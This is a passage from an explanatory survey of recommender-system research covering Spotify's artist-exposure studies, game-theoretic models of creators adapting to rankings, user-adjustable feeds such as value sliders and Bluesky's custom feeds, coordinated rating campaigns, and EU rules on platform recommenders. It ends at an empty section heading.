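Spotify's researchers have studied since at least 2018 whether giving lesser-known artists more exposure makes listeners less satisfied. In *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues used past records to estimate how listeners would respond to rankings that spread exposure more evenly among artists. Such methods reweight responses recorded under the old system. If the old system showed someone a playlist 20% of the time and a new one would show it 60% of the time, each recorded response to that playlist counts three times. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that fairness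 to artists could improve substantially without a noticeable fall in listener satisfaction.

The result depends on what counts as fair. Abdollahpouri, Anderton and colleagues, in *Target-Aware Aggregate Diversification in Recommendation*, assume that the platform decides, without input from artists, what percentage of recommendations each group of artists should receive. Their method is designed to reach that target while departing as little as possible from listeners' preferences.

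In *Mostra* (2022), Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues used a week of listening data from 10 million Spotify users, covering more than 500 million sessions. In a random sample of 100 million sessions, they compared satisfaction, measured by the number of tracks people played without skipping, with the shares of three kinds of track.

| Kind of track | Definition | Satisfaction as the share rises |
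|---|---|---|
| Emerging artist | The artist is of middling popularity, for example in the middle half | No correlation |
| Boosted | Spotify wants to promote it for strategic reasons | No correlation |
| Discovery | The listener has never played the artist | Falls |

Listeners seem to mind unfamiliar artists more than unpopular ones, and a band with a small following may be someone's old favourite. However, Spotify's recommender had presumably already picked emerging artists each listener was likely to enjoy, so the lack of correlation doesn't show what would happen if it played many more of them. The example definition also leaves out the least popular quarter of artists.

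Skip data may make unfamiliar music look less satisfying to listeners than it is. In a user study by Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, promoting less popular songs made recommendations less familiar but didn't reduce people's satisfaction with the list. The unfamiliar songs gave them a sense of discovery, which could increase satisfaction. A listener who skips four new songs and loves the fifth might consider the session a success, even though the skip data would count it as mostly a failure.

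Bugliarello and colleagues also built a system to balance these goals. It predicts whether the listener will finish each track, then assembles a playlist one track at a time, favouring tracks that serve artists or Spotify while checking the effect on predicted satisfaction. Staff can adjust the balance for each playlist, giving more room to new artists on Fresh Finds than on a nostalgic list such as All Out 90s. In tests on recorded data, the system served artists and the platform better than existing methods, with no loss to listeners. This was possible because satisfaction varied widely among emerging-artist tracks, so the system could choose the ones that suited the listener.

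### A model that multiplies the benefits

Unger, Li and colleagues claim gains for both listeners and artists in *MS-Bridge* (2026). They score each item by multiplying the listener's benefit by the artist's and taking the square root. An item worth 9 to listeners and 1 to artists scores 3, as does one worth 1 to listeners and 9 to artists, while a compromise worth 4 to each scores 4. The rule therefore picks the compromise, which no weighted sum would do. It also doesn't require converting one party's benefit into the other's units, because measuring listening in seconds instead of minutes changes every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

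They illustrate the rule with a simulation of 1,000 listeners and 100 artists, ten of them superstars, in which each listener receives one recommendation.

| What the ranking maximises | Average benefit to listeners | Artists recommended to anyone | Listeners matched with a lesser-known artist they would love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' benefit | 0.875 | 10% | 0 |
| Artists' benefit | 0.214 | 100% | 50 |
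| The product | 0.848 | 100% | 990 |

Listeners give up 3% of their benefit, and every artist gets some exposure. But this result depends largely on the assumptions. Each listener has a 5% chance of being a potential fan of each of the 90 lesser-known artists, so 99% of listeners are potential fans of at least one, and the system has that information. A listener gets a benefit of about 0.875 from a superstar, 0.855 from an undiscovered favourite and 0.18 from any other lesser-known artist. If the system chose the wrong lesser-known artist for one listener in five, the average benefit would drop to 0.72, a loss of 18% instead of 3%.

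Unger and colleagues also tested a neural network on recorded data from Spotify, Last.fm and Alibaba, and report improvements on every measure for both listeners and artists. They report gains of 10% and 15% over the best weighted-sum competitor on the product score, which their model is designed to maximise. In a simulation of 15 rounds of recommendations, most listeners and artists benefited, and the model's lead grew over time.

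### Whether the gains would last, and who would pay

These results may not carry over to a live service. Recorded data cover responses to songs that an earlier system played, so they contain little evidence about artists hardly anyone has heard. In simulations, researchers have to assume what listeners like. A randomised trial with real listeners would address both problems, but a small one, like the experiments on X and Facebook, wouldn't show how artists would adapt. The Discovery Mode pilot had a similar limitation, because the first artists to join gained partly at the expense of those who hadn't.

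An average can also hide large losses among a small group of listeners. If 90% of listeners lost nothing and 10% lost a fifth of their enjoyment, the average would fall by only 2%. *Equity by Design* (2026) examines what is lost when a platform guarantees artists a minimum of exposure, given differences between groups of listeners and the platform's own business constraints.

Recommending lesser-known artists does listeners little harm when Spotify has several songs that would suit them about equally well, or when they want something new. It does more harm when they want familiar music, or when a quota or a paid boost leads Spotify to play a song to people it doesn't suit. New artists are the hardest case, because Spotify can find out who likes them only by playing their songs to some people who don't. This is a small annoyance for those listeners, and most of the benefit goes to the artist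 and the artist's future fans.

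## Mathematical models of creators who adapt to the ranking

Small trials can't show how creators would adapt to a new ranking, so researchers often invent a tiny platform, specify what everyone on it wants, and work out what happens. The results are exact for the invented platform, but whether they apply to a real one depends on how closely real creators resemble the invented ones.

### Two creators and eight users

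*Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a platform with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator's content and three prefer the second's. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform.

The recommender matches each user to the creator they like best, so the first creator gets five users and the second gets three. The second creator leaves, and all eight users see the first creator's content from then on. This leaves the three who preferred the second creator permanently worse off, even though every match was the best available at the time.

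One of the first creator's five users likes both creators almost equally. If the platform sends that user to the second creator, each creator has four users and both stay. Invented numbers can show the size of the effect. Each user gets 10 from their preferred creator, except the nearly indifferent user, who gets 6 from the first and 5 from the second. The second creator's three fans would get only 2 from the first.

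| Policy | Users' total in period 1 | In each later period | Over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each user | 76 | 52 | 544 |
| One user reassigned | 75 | 75 | 750 |

The reassigned user gives up 1 per period, and three others each keep 8 that they would have lost. Boutilier and colleagues call the first creator's loss small, which is true relative to its original five users. But under the best-match policy it would soon have had all eight users, so it has the most to lose from the change.

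The remedy also depends on the threshold. If each creator needed five users to stay, no assignment could keep both, and if each needed three, both would stay without it. The platform has to know the threshold and which user is nearly indifferent. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions of full information, fixed tastes and no rival platforms are unrealistic. The three Google researchers wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a longer version of the paper, that few if any large platforms optimised across all their users and creators at once.

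### Guaranteeing creators an audience

A platform could instead promise every creator a minimum audience. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use control theory, the engineering study of systems with feedback, to examine such promises. Their example has three creators and three groups of users, who value the creators' work as follows:

| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
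|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creators who receive less than about 10% of recommendations are likely to leave. If everyone sees their best match, Creator 2 gets 10 recommendations out of 210, or under 5%, and leaves. Members of Group 3 then see Creator 1 instead, and the value each gets falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

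If 10% is a firm cutoff, the total value to users drops from 189 to 182 when Creator 2 leaves. The platform can keep Creator 2 by also showing its work to 11 people in Group 2, who lose 0.5 each, for a total of 183.5. But a promise of 21 recommendations to every creator also covers Creator 3, whom almost nobody likes, and reduces the total to 164.6, which is worse for users as a whole than losing Creator 2.

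De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to scale each creator's minimum to how much users value the work. In this example, a rule that gives Creator 2 its 21 recommendations entitles Creator 3 to less than one. But the rule relies on the platform's estimates of that value, which can be too low for creators whom few people have seen. De Pasquale and colleagues also point out that an unpopular creator may be the only one presenting a particular viewpoint, or may improve with support.

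### A game in which content never settles

Creators can also change what they make. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, prove that a platform may have no equilibrium in fixed strategies, meaning one in which each creator sticks to a single choice. The game below follows the one in their proof, with invented topics and numbers. Two creators each choose one topic, and three viewers value the topics as follows:

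| Topic | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cooking | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The platform shows each viewer whichever of the two videos they value more, and creators want as many views as possible. Football beats cooking by two viewers to one, because Ben and Cleo prefer it. Cooking beats travel in the same way, and travel beats football. Whichever creator is behind can therefore always get ahead by switching:

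| What happens | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Football | Cooking | 2–1 |
| Creator 2 switches | Football | Travel | 1–2 |
| Creator 1 switches | Cooking | Travel | 2–1 |
| Creator 2 switches | Cooking | Football | 1–2 |
| Creator 1 switches | Travel | Football | 2–1 |
| Creator 2 switches | Travel | Cooking | 1–2 |
| Creator 1 switches | Football | Cooking | 2–1 |

After six switches, the creators are back where they started. If both made the same video, they would split the views, and each could do better by switching to the topic that beats it. This is oscillation in the strict sense, even though the platform never changes its ranking rule. Facebook's reversal on political content, by contrast, came from its owner.

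At every step of the cycle, two of the three viewers get their favourite topic and the third gets their second choice, for a total of 2.3. The viewers take turns getting their second choice, and none of them is given content they dislike.

The game does have an equilibrium if creators choose at random, picking each topic a third of the time. Viewers do worse under it because both creators pick the same topic one time in three, which leaves one viewer with nothing they like. The average total falls to 2.0.

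### What would stop the cycle

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that a recommender cannot guarantee a fixed-strategy equilibrium if it treats creators fairly and always shows something. They call a recommender fair if it never shows a viewer an item they have no interest in, gives equally good items equal chances, gives the best match the highest chance, and chooses each viewer's recommendation without regard to the other viewers on the platform.

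Their solution is to sometimes show nothing. The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1, discards every item that the viewer values at less than that number, and picks at random from the rest. If no items are left, it shows nothing. Each item's chance of appearing then equals its Shapley value, the share it would get under a standard formula for dividing a joint gain according to what each participant adds.

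In the football game, each creator would then expect 1.15 views whenever the two chose different topics, so neither would gain by switching and the cycle would stop. But the platform would show nothing 23% of the time, and viewers' total satisfaction would fall from 2.3 to 1.77. In one of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, the rule instead raises total satisfaction from 2 to 2.145. They prove that viewers can end up arbitrarily far below the best possible outcome both under this rule and when the platform always shows the best match.

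Showing nothing makes more sense for advertisements inside an app, since a user who sees no ad carries on with what they were doing. If seeing no ad is the best outcome for the user, the loss under the Shapley rule is at most a factor of four.

Splitting views in proportion to viewers' interest would not stop this cycle, because football would still beat cooking by about 1.64 views to 1.36. High switching costs would stop it, because a creator will stay with football if learning to cook on camera costs more than the creator can earn before the rival responds.

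Quality can cycle, as topics can. Suppose two creators compete for one viewer worth 1 to them, and a video of quality q costs q to make. If one creator makes a video of quality 0.5, the other does best with slightly more, say 0.51, and they keep outdoing each other until quality nears 1 and winning is no longer profitable. One then gives up, so the other can cut quality to almost nothing and still win, and the race starts again. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) proves that its model of this kind of race has no fixed-strategy equilibrium, whatever users' tastes are.

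Proportional rewards help here because a slightly better video earns slightly more instead of taking the whole prize. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) uses an older economic result to show that if creators share a fixed pot in proportion to quality, and each extra improvement costs at least as much as the last, there is exactly one equilibrium in fixed strategies.

### When creators make the same thing

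Jagadeesan and colleagues mainly study whether creators specialise. Suppose half the users care only about humour and half only about information, and a video with one unit of either costs 1 to make. In the version of the model they examine most closely, a video with one unit of both costs 2^(β/2), where β measures how steeply costs rise with quality. This cost is about 1.41 for β = 1, 2 for β = 2, and 4 for β = 4.

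The exponent β sets how steeply a video's cost rises with its quality. If two groups of users have nothing in common and β is at most 2, one video for both groups costs no more than two separate ones, and there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same blend. If β is higher, creators make different genres. In general, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. It is 4 at an angle of 60 degrees and rises without limit as the groups become alike. It doesn't depend on the number of creators, so more competition doesn't by itself bring more variety.

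In the example, each group gets about 71% of the value it would get from an equally expensive video made just for it. Here, production costs and competition lead to the middling content that people complain about, even though the recommender gives each user their best match. Creators who all make the same blend earn no profit on average. Specialists can profit because they have less competition within each genre.

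The ranking can also push creators to make similar content. In Hron, Krauth and colleagues' *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), the chance that a user sees an item is proportional to e^(score/τ). The platform nearly always shows the best match when τ is low, and spreads recommendations more widely when τ is high, for instance because it is exploring (trying out items to learn how people respond).

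Suppose 75 of 100 viewers like football and 25 like chess. A video scores 1 with each viewer who likes its topic and 0 with the others. Four of five creators already make football videos, and the fifth is choosing a topic.

| Fifth creator's topic | Viewers if the platform always shows the best match | Viewers if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 20 | 20 |
| Chess | 25 | 16 |

With τ at 1, chess fans see the chess video only 40% of the time, so the fifth creator makes football videos too. Exploration can therefore reduce variety, although platforms such as Spotify need it to find an audience for new artists. This result applies less to short trials of new items, because τ in this model spreads recommendations permanently. At low τ, creators look for niches and defend them, but there may be no equilibrium and the content may keep changing.

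Hron and colleagues tested this with simulated creators and tastes estimated from real film ratings and music listening. In both datasets, the creators converged on nearly identical content at τ = 1, whether there were 10 or 100 of them. In the film data, where 71% of users were men, a more detailed model of tastes gave creators a stronger incentive to make content that suited men.

Platforms may need to estimate users' tastes differently when creators adapt to the ranking. They usually shrink their estimates of each user's tastes to avoid overreacting to a few clicks. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) reports simulations, based on film ratings and Amazon reviews, in which the amount of shrinking that served users best was lower when creators adapted than when the content was fixed. A platform that chooses the amount using past data alone could therefore shrink its estimates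 too much.

### Paying creators to serve small audiences

Creators may also ignore a small group of viewers because a larger group brings them more reward. Suppose 80 viewers like football and 20 like chess, and each viewer brings in a reward of 1, split equally among the creators who cover that viewer's topic. If three creators all cover football, each earns about 27. A creator who switched to chess would earn 20, so none of them switches, and the chess fans get no content on their topic.

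Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, prove that a broad class of reward rules can keep welfare, meaning users' benefit minus creators' costs, below the best achievable level. Under these rules, a better match earns at least as much as a worse one, a rival's improvement never raises anyone else's reward, and the total paid out never falls when a creator improves. Paying by views and paying by engagement both meet these conditions. For any such rule, there are audiences for which every equilibrium loses at least 1/K of the best achievable welfare, where K is the number of items recommended to each user. With ten recommendations, the loss for these audiences is at least 10%. The result concerns unfavourable cases, so it doesn't mean that YouTube or Spotify loses that much.

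Yao and colleagues propose "backward rewarding", which drops the requirement that the total never falls. In the example, the platform could pay football creators 80 in total when there are two of them but only 54 when there are three. A third creator would earn 18 from football or 20 from chess, so they would choose chess. All 100 viewers would then have something they like.

Every game with backward rewards has an equilibrium in fixed strategies, and the platform can design the rewards so that the best equilibrium maximises welfare, though creators might still settle on a worse one. The Shapley rule also uses backward rewards. Yao and colleagues assume that the platform knows exactly how well each item suits each user. A platform would also struggle to explain to two football creators that their pay fell because a third started making good football videos.

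Reward rules also affect whether a platform gets a few excellent items or a better average. Take a simple case of Zhu and colleagues' model, in which three creators compete for a total reward of 1 and quality q costs q². In equilibrium the creators vary their quality at random, with these results:

| Reward rule | Average quality | Expected quality of the best item |
|---|---|---|
| The best creator takes everything | 0.50 | 0.75 |
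| The top two split it equally | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A user who watches only the top recommendation would prefer the first rule, and one who scrolls through everything would prefer the second. Under the first rule, a fourth creator could not make a profit at any level of quality. For example, a video of quality 0.5 would cost 0.25 to make but would beat all three rivals only one time in eight, for an expected reward of 0.125.

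Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in this barrier, because if more and more creators shared a fixed reward, each would have less to spend and average quality would collapse. They also show that a platform can raise quality by charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the rewards. YouTube's new requirement of 8,000 hours of viewing is also an entry barrier, but newcomers don't pay into a fund for the best videos.

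### A platform that chooses ads and content together

Most of these models leave out advertisers. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a single platform that earns money only from ads. The platform can show a viewer an ad, which earns money immediately, or a creator's work, which gives the creator a reason to put in more effort. Each viewer likes one category of content and gets nothing from other categories or from ads. Every item or ad takes the same amount of attention, and viewers can't skip the parts of the feed they don't like. They leave if the feed as a whole isn't worth their time.

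The central result is that the platform deliberately shows people some content that isn't worth their attention. In an invented example, a creator has 100 fans, each fan's benefit equals the quality of the work, and each viewing takes attention worth 1 unit of benefit.

| Who sees the work | Quality | Fans' net benefit | Other viewers' net benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fans | 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
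| 100 fans and 100 others | 3.5 | 250 | −100 | 150 |

The larger audience motivates the creator to do better work. The other 100 viewers are worse off, but they stay as long as the rest of their feed makes up for it. Since each ad also takes 1 unit of a viewer's attention, the platform can now show 150 ads instead of 100 before viewers start to leave. The platform profits from the irrelevant recommendations, which an outside observer might mistake for errors.

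In this model, if only ten people will see a creator's work, the creator makes little effort, and the result isn't worth even those ten people's attention. The platform therefore gives a creator either a substantial audience or none, which Chen, Li and Preuss call an "attention cliff". In a June 2026 draft of the paper, they divide creators into four groups by ability. The least able get no audience, the next group reaches only people interested in its category, a more able group reaches some outsiders too, and the most able reach everyone.

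If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued quality, it would choose the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers, because viewers tolerate more ads in a more enjoyable feed. It would then add ads until the feed was barely worth opening, leaving viewers with no net benefit from using the platform.

A platform with less information has to leave viewers some of the benefit. It also recommends creators to fewer people, so creators make less effort and niche categories may disappear. According to the June draft, this implies that privacy rules could reduce variety.

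In the model, when a platform can reward creators with money as well as exposure, higher ad prices make users' attention too valuable to use on irrelevant recommendations. The platform pays its best creators more and shows people more of what they like. Chen, Li and Preuss suggest testing this by checking whether platforms that earn more per ad rely more on payments to creators and make more relevant recommendations.

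Advertisers in this model pay the same for every view and don't mind what appears beside their ads. They would therefore never boycott a platform over its content, as some did with YouTube in 2017, and the model can't show how advertisers' preferences affect which topics creators choose. The model also assumes that ads only take up viewers' attention, whereas in reality people who respond to a fraudulent ad on Facebook can lose their savings.

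### Do real creators behave like this?

The evidence that creators respond to attention is fairly strong. Chen, Li and Preuss cite a study of Reddit by Srinivasan (2024), which found that anonymous posters responded strongly to attention even when they had little chance of earning money or a reputation. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research on musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments. Hron and colleagues point to the industry that adapts websites to Google's updates. YouTube creators made longer videos when watch time counted, and publishers and political parties said that Facebook's 2018 change rewarded more negative posts.

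These cases show that creators move toward what a ranking rewards, but not that they find the best response or reach an equilibrium. The evidence for cycling is weaker still, because a proof that creators could cycle doesn't show that any have. On a platform with millions of creators, some may take up football as others abandon it, leaving the overall supply about the same.

The content on a platform can also change when creators do little or no strategic planning. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking by engagement as a "selection environment" from which creators learn which messages spread. Content will also shift if unsuccessful creators give up and newcomers copy those who remain.

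Platforms have trouble measuring how creators adapt to a ranking. Hron and colleagues explain that a platform can't easily split creators into test groups without showing each group's work to only some users, and that creators take time to adapt. They propose testing a new ranking on simulated creators before launch. The results would be only as accurate as the assumptions about how creators behave, and Hron and colleagues warn against treating the results as definitive.

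Some of the models' conclusions need much more rational creators than others:

| Conclusion | What creators have to do | If creators are less rational |
|---|---|---|
| A niche creator leaves | Give up when the audience is too small | Still holds |
| Topics cycle | Notice a rival's topic and switch to beat it | Holds for short-sighted creators, but not for those who stick to one topic out of habit |
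| Heavy exploration leads to sameness | Make small changes that bring more exposure | Probably holds, since Hron and colleagues' simulated creators did only this |
| Specialisation begins at an exact threshold | Choose quality and genre at random in exact proportions | The threshold may be wrong, though high costs should still discourage blends |
| Backward rewards increase variety | Work out that a crowded topic pays less | Fails if creators pursue views regardless of pay |
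| Newcomers stay away from ranked prizes | Judge their chances correctly | Fails if newcomers are overconfident |
| Platforms show irrelevant content to motivate creators | Make more effort for a larger audience | Holds in outline, but the exact amounts change |

Most of these models also keep the ranking rule fixed while creators adapt. X changed its published weights several times between August and December 2026, so its creators may never have had time to reach an equilibrium between changes.

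## Feeds whose weights users set, and laws that require a choice

In most of the systems described so far, the owner sets the weights and users can only react to the result. Researchers and some companies have tried giving users some of that control, and European law now requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative feed. How much this helps depends on which parts of the ranking users can change and how many users change them.

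### A slider for each of 19 values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let people re-rank their X feeds by 19 human values. Epstein and colleagues used the same list of values to find that X's selection went slightly against what its users cared about.

A language model, GPT-4o, first labels each post. It receives the post's text, images and links, definitions of all 19 values, and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. For each value, it returns a whole number from 0 (the post is unrelated to the value or contradicts it) to 6 (the post strongly supports it). The researchers compared these labels with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's labels were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points from the average of the others. The model was therefore about as reliable as a single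 person, but either could easily be off by a point.

The user then sets a slider for each value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. The score has the same form as a platform's ranking score, with values in place of predicted actions:

score = (slider₁ × label₁) + (slider₂ × label₂) + … + (slider₁₉ × label₁₉)

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. The labels below are invented.

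| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects food for a family | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| A colleague thanks her team for an award | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| A football result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cruel joke about a homeless man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A businessman boasts of crushing a rival | 0 | 3 | 6 | −1.5 |

The cruel joke ties with the football result because labels never go below 0. Raising the weight on caring brings in kind posts but doesn't push unkind ones below neutral ones. To do that, the user would have to find another value that the joke expresses, perhaps pleasure, and lower its weight.

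Posts with the same score keep the order X gave them. With only one slider in use, a couple of hundred posts each get one of seven possible scores, so X's ranking still determines much of the order.

### Whether people recognised their own settings

In March 2025, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed each person two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, drawn from the same pool of about 270. One kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a value the person held strongly. Participants said which feed contained more of that value, and each person did this for four values. They were right 76.1% of the time, and 52 people got all four right, compared with about nine expected if everyone had guessed.

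That July, 250 people set sliders themselves. The researchers let some of them change only one, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all 19. Participants then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. The last column below is an estimate of how often people could tell the feeds apart, assuming they otherwise guessed and were right half the time.

| How the feed was ranked | Right answers | Could really tell |
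|---|---|---|
| By one value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| By one slider the person chose | 72.6% | 45% |
| By two or more sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

Most of the drop came with the move from one slider to several, and adding more made little difference. A blend is harder to recognise because no single value stands out, but it could still be what the person wanted. Some values were also much easier to spot than others. People were right 90% of the time when identifying feeds ranked by "caring". They did no better than chance with "respect" (avoiding upsetting others), although only 17 people saw that feed.

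These results show that the sliders worked, but not that people would choose to use them. The researchers asked participants to recognise a feed, not to say whether they preferred it, and each person used the system for a single session. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with their answers to the values questionnaire at 0.39 on average, so what people wanted to see only partly matched what they valued. Some of them found 19 sliders overwhelming, while people limited to a few sliders complained about having to choose.

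The system also reorders only posts that X has already selected for the For You feed. If none of them expresses achievement, the achievement slider has no effect. A platform that adopted the method could apply it to its whole pool of posts, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect the platform would add the value score to its engagement predictions instead of replacing them. The owner would then decide how much the 19 sliders together counted against predicted engagement.

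### What Instagram and Bluesky let users change

Instagram's control, called Your Algorithm, lets people edit a list of topics that Instagram drafts from what they have done in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram began testing it in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed that June. Someone who never opens the list keeps a feed based on what Instagram infers from their behaviour.

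Choosing topics gives users much less precise control than choosing values. A user can ask for more football, but has no obvious way to use a list of topics to ask for football without the abuse. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that people also can't use the tool to see more posts from the accounts they follow. Later in June, Instagram tested new features and new places to open the tool, but *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that the tests left out some of users' biggest requests.

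Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people subscribe to different ranking algorithms, and outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help users write their own. Most subscribers don't need to set any weights, because they can pick a feed whose author has already done so. But the author may have their own goals. An author who wanted to earn money from a popular feed would have much the same reasons as a platform to favour posts that hold attention, though a dissatisfied subscriber could switch feeds without leaving the network.

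| | Value sliders | Instagram's Your Algorithm | Bluesky's feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | How much each value counts | Topics to see more or less of | Which algorithm to use, or the rules of a new one |
| Who decides the rest | X selects the posts to be reordered | Instagram sets the weights on likes, comments and so on | The feed's author sets the rules, and Bluesky runs the app |
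| Ads | The experiment left them out | Meta's auction selects them | Subscribers can change feeds but don't set advertising policy |

None of these controls lets users decide how many ads they see or how much advertisers must pay to reach them. A user who fills their feed with caring posts could still see an ad for an investment scam between those posts.

### Whether people narrow their own feeds

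People who control their feeds may shut out views they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, relative to what the rest of the population sees. Another remedy is "bridging", which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide.

Kim and colleagues found less narrowing than this worry implies when they interviewed young adults whose reactions to news didn't match what they said they wanted. They had identified the mismatch by comparing how each person reacted to eight posts in one minute with how that person divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed.

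When the interviewees arranged a feed for an invented person, they talked mostly about balance and accuracy, and only five of the 20 mentioned entertainment. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random orderings did, yet mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as evenly.

However, the researchers chose the 15 posts to include both sides, and people may be more even-handed when they edit a feed for a stranger than for themselves. When Milli and colleagues had users rate tweets for themselves and built feeds from those ratings, the feeds contained fewer tweets from political opponents than Twitter's ranking did.

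Four of Kim and colleagues' interviewees produced something close to the engagement-ranked feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Sliders wouldn't have helped those two unless somebody else had rated the sources.

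### Users who rate posts for other people's benefit

Users can also influence a ranking without official controls by changing what they click. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had interacted with something, or avoided it, to affect what others saw. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

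In the model, a platform predicts each person's taste from patterns in everyone's ratings and ignores patterns too weak to be worth learning. Suppose 100 mainstream readers each rate a bestseller 5, four other readers each rate a niche book 5, and neither group has any interest in the other's book. A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for the bestseller and 10 for the niche book. If the platform ignores patterns with a strength of 20 or less, it recommends the bestseller to all 104 readers.

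Now 50 of the mainstream readers give the niche book a 4 that they don't mean. The strength of the weaker of the two patterns in the ratings (the second singular value) rises to about 20.5. The platform now learns that pattern, and the four niche readers get their book. The 50 helpers still get the bestseller because they rated it higher.

| | Honest ratings | With 50 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who get their favourite | 100 | 104 |
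| Readers' total benefit | 500 | 520 |
| Sum of all ratings | 520 | 720 |

If engagement is the sum of all ratings, it rises by 38%, while readers' benefit rises by 4%. By that measure, a protest against the platform's algorithm helps the platform. This follows directly from the definition, which counts the 200 points of ratings that the helpers add. A real platform may gain much less from likes that people don't mean, particularly if advertisers use those likes to decide whom to target.

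Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend books, and chose ten authors whom it rarely suggested when the alternatives were popular. When a reader liked one of these authors, the model recommended that author between 7% and 58% of the time before the campaign, depending on the author, and at least 90% of the time afterwards. Its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. But 80% of the readers of popular books took part in the campaign, and each author had only 10 to 26 fans in the test. The method doesn't depend on the campaigners' motives, so a network of bots might be able to promote a scam in the same way.

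### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms of service. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option "not based on profiling", meaning one that doesn't use personal data to predict what someone will like.

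Neither duty has changed much for most users. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures in early 2025 and found long lists of signals but little about how much each one counted. Only TikTok and Snap said anything about weights, and both said that engagement counted most. No platform disclosed how it judged whether a recommender was working well. X's published weights are far more informative, although they don't explain the trained model.

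The alternative feeds are usually chronological or the same for everyone. They are often hard to find, and few people use them. A platform can satisfy Article 38 with a feed that nobody enjoys, then point to its low use as proof that people prefer the default.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with a different conflict, between very large platforms and the businesses that depend on them to reach customers. The act calls these platforms "gatekeepers", and Article 6(5) forbids them from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. For instance, a gatekeeper that runs an online shop can't move its own headphones up the results just because it earns more from them. Article 13 forbids companies from getting around such rules through the design of a recommender.

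The DMA mainly protects rival businesses and users' freedom to choose between them. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) concludes that the DMA limits some uses of a platform's power to steer people but doesn't regulate the power itself. A feed that promotes angry posts by strangers doesn't favour the owner's products, so the ban on self-preferencing doesn't cover it. Enforcement is also difficult, since outsiders often can't tell whether an item ranks highly because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because it suits the platform.

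In 2026 the European Commission used the DSA to challenge what the default designs do to people:

| Date | Platform | The Commission's concern | Response or possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll, or face a fine of up to $12 billion |
| November | TikTok | A For You feed that could lead children and vulnerable users to harmful content | TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" |
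| December | Facebook and Instagram | Scam ads | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms its findings |

The July findings are preliminary (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*), as are those on scam ads. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features the European Commission considers addictive. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports the dispute with TikTok. In the scam case, the Commission relies on Meta's duty to assess and reduce risks, and notes that the danger stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

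These cases could affect far more people than the right to a second feed. If 2% of users switch to an alternative, a change to the default feed reaches the other 98%.

### Instagram's case against removing the algorithm

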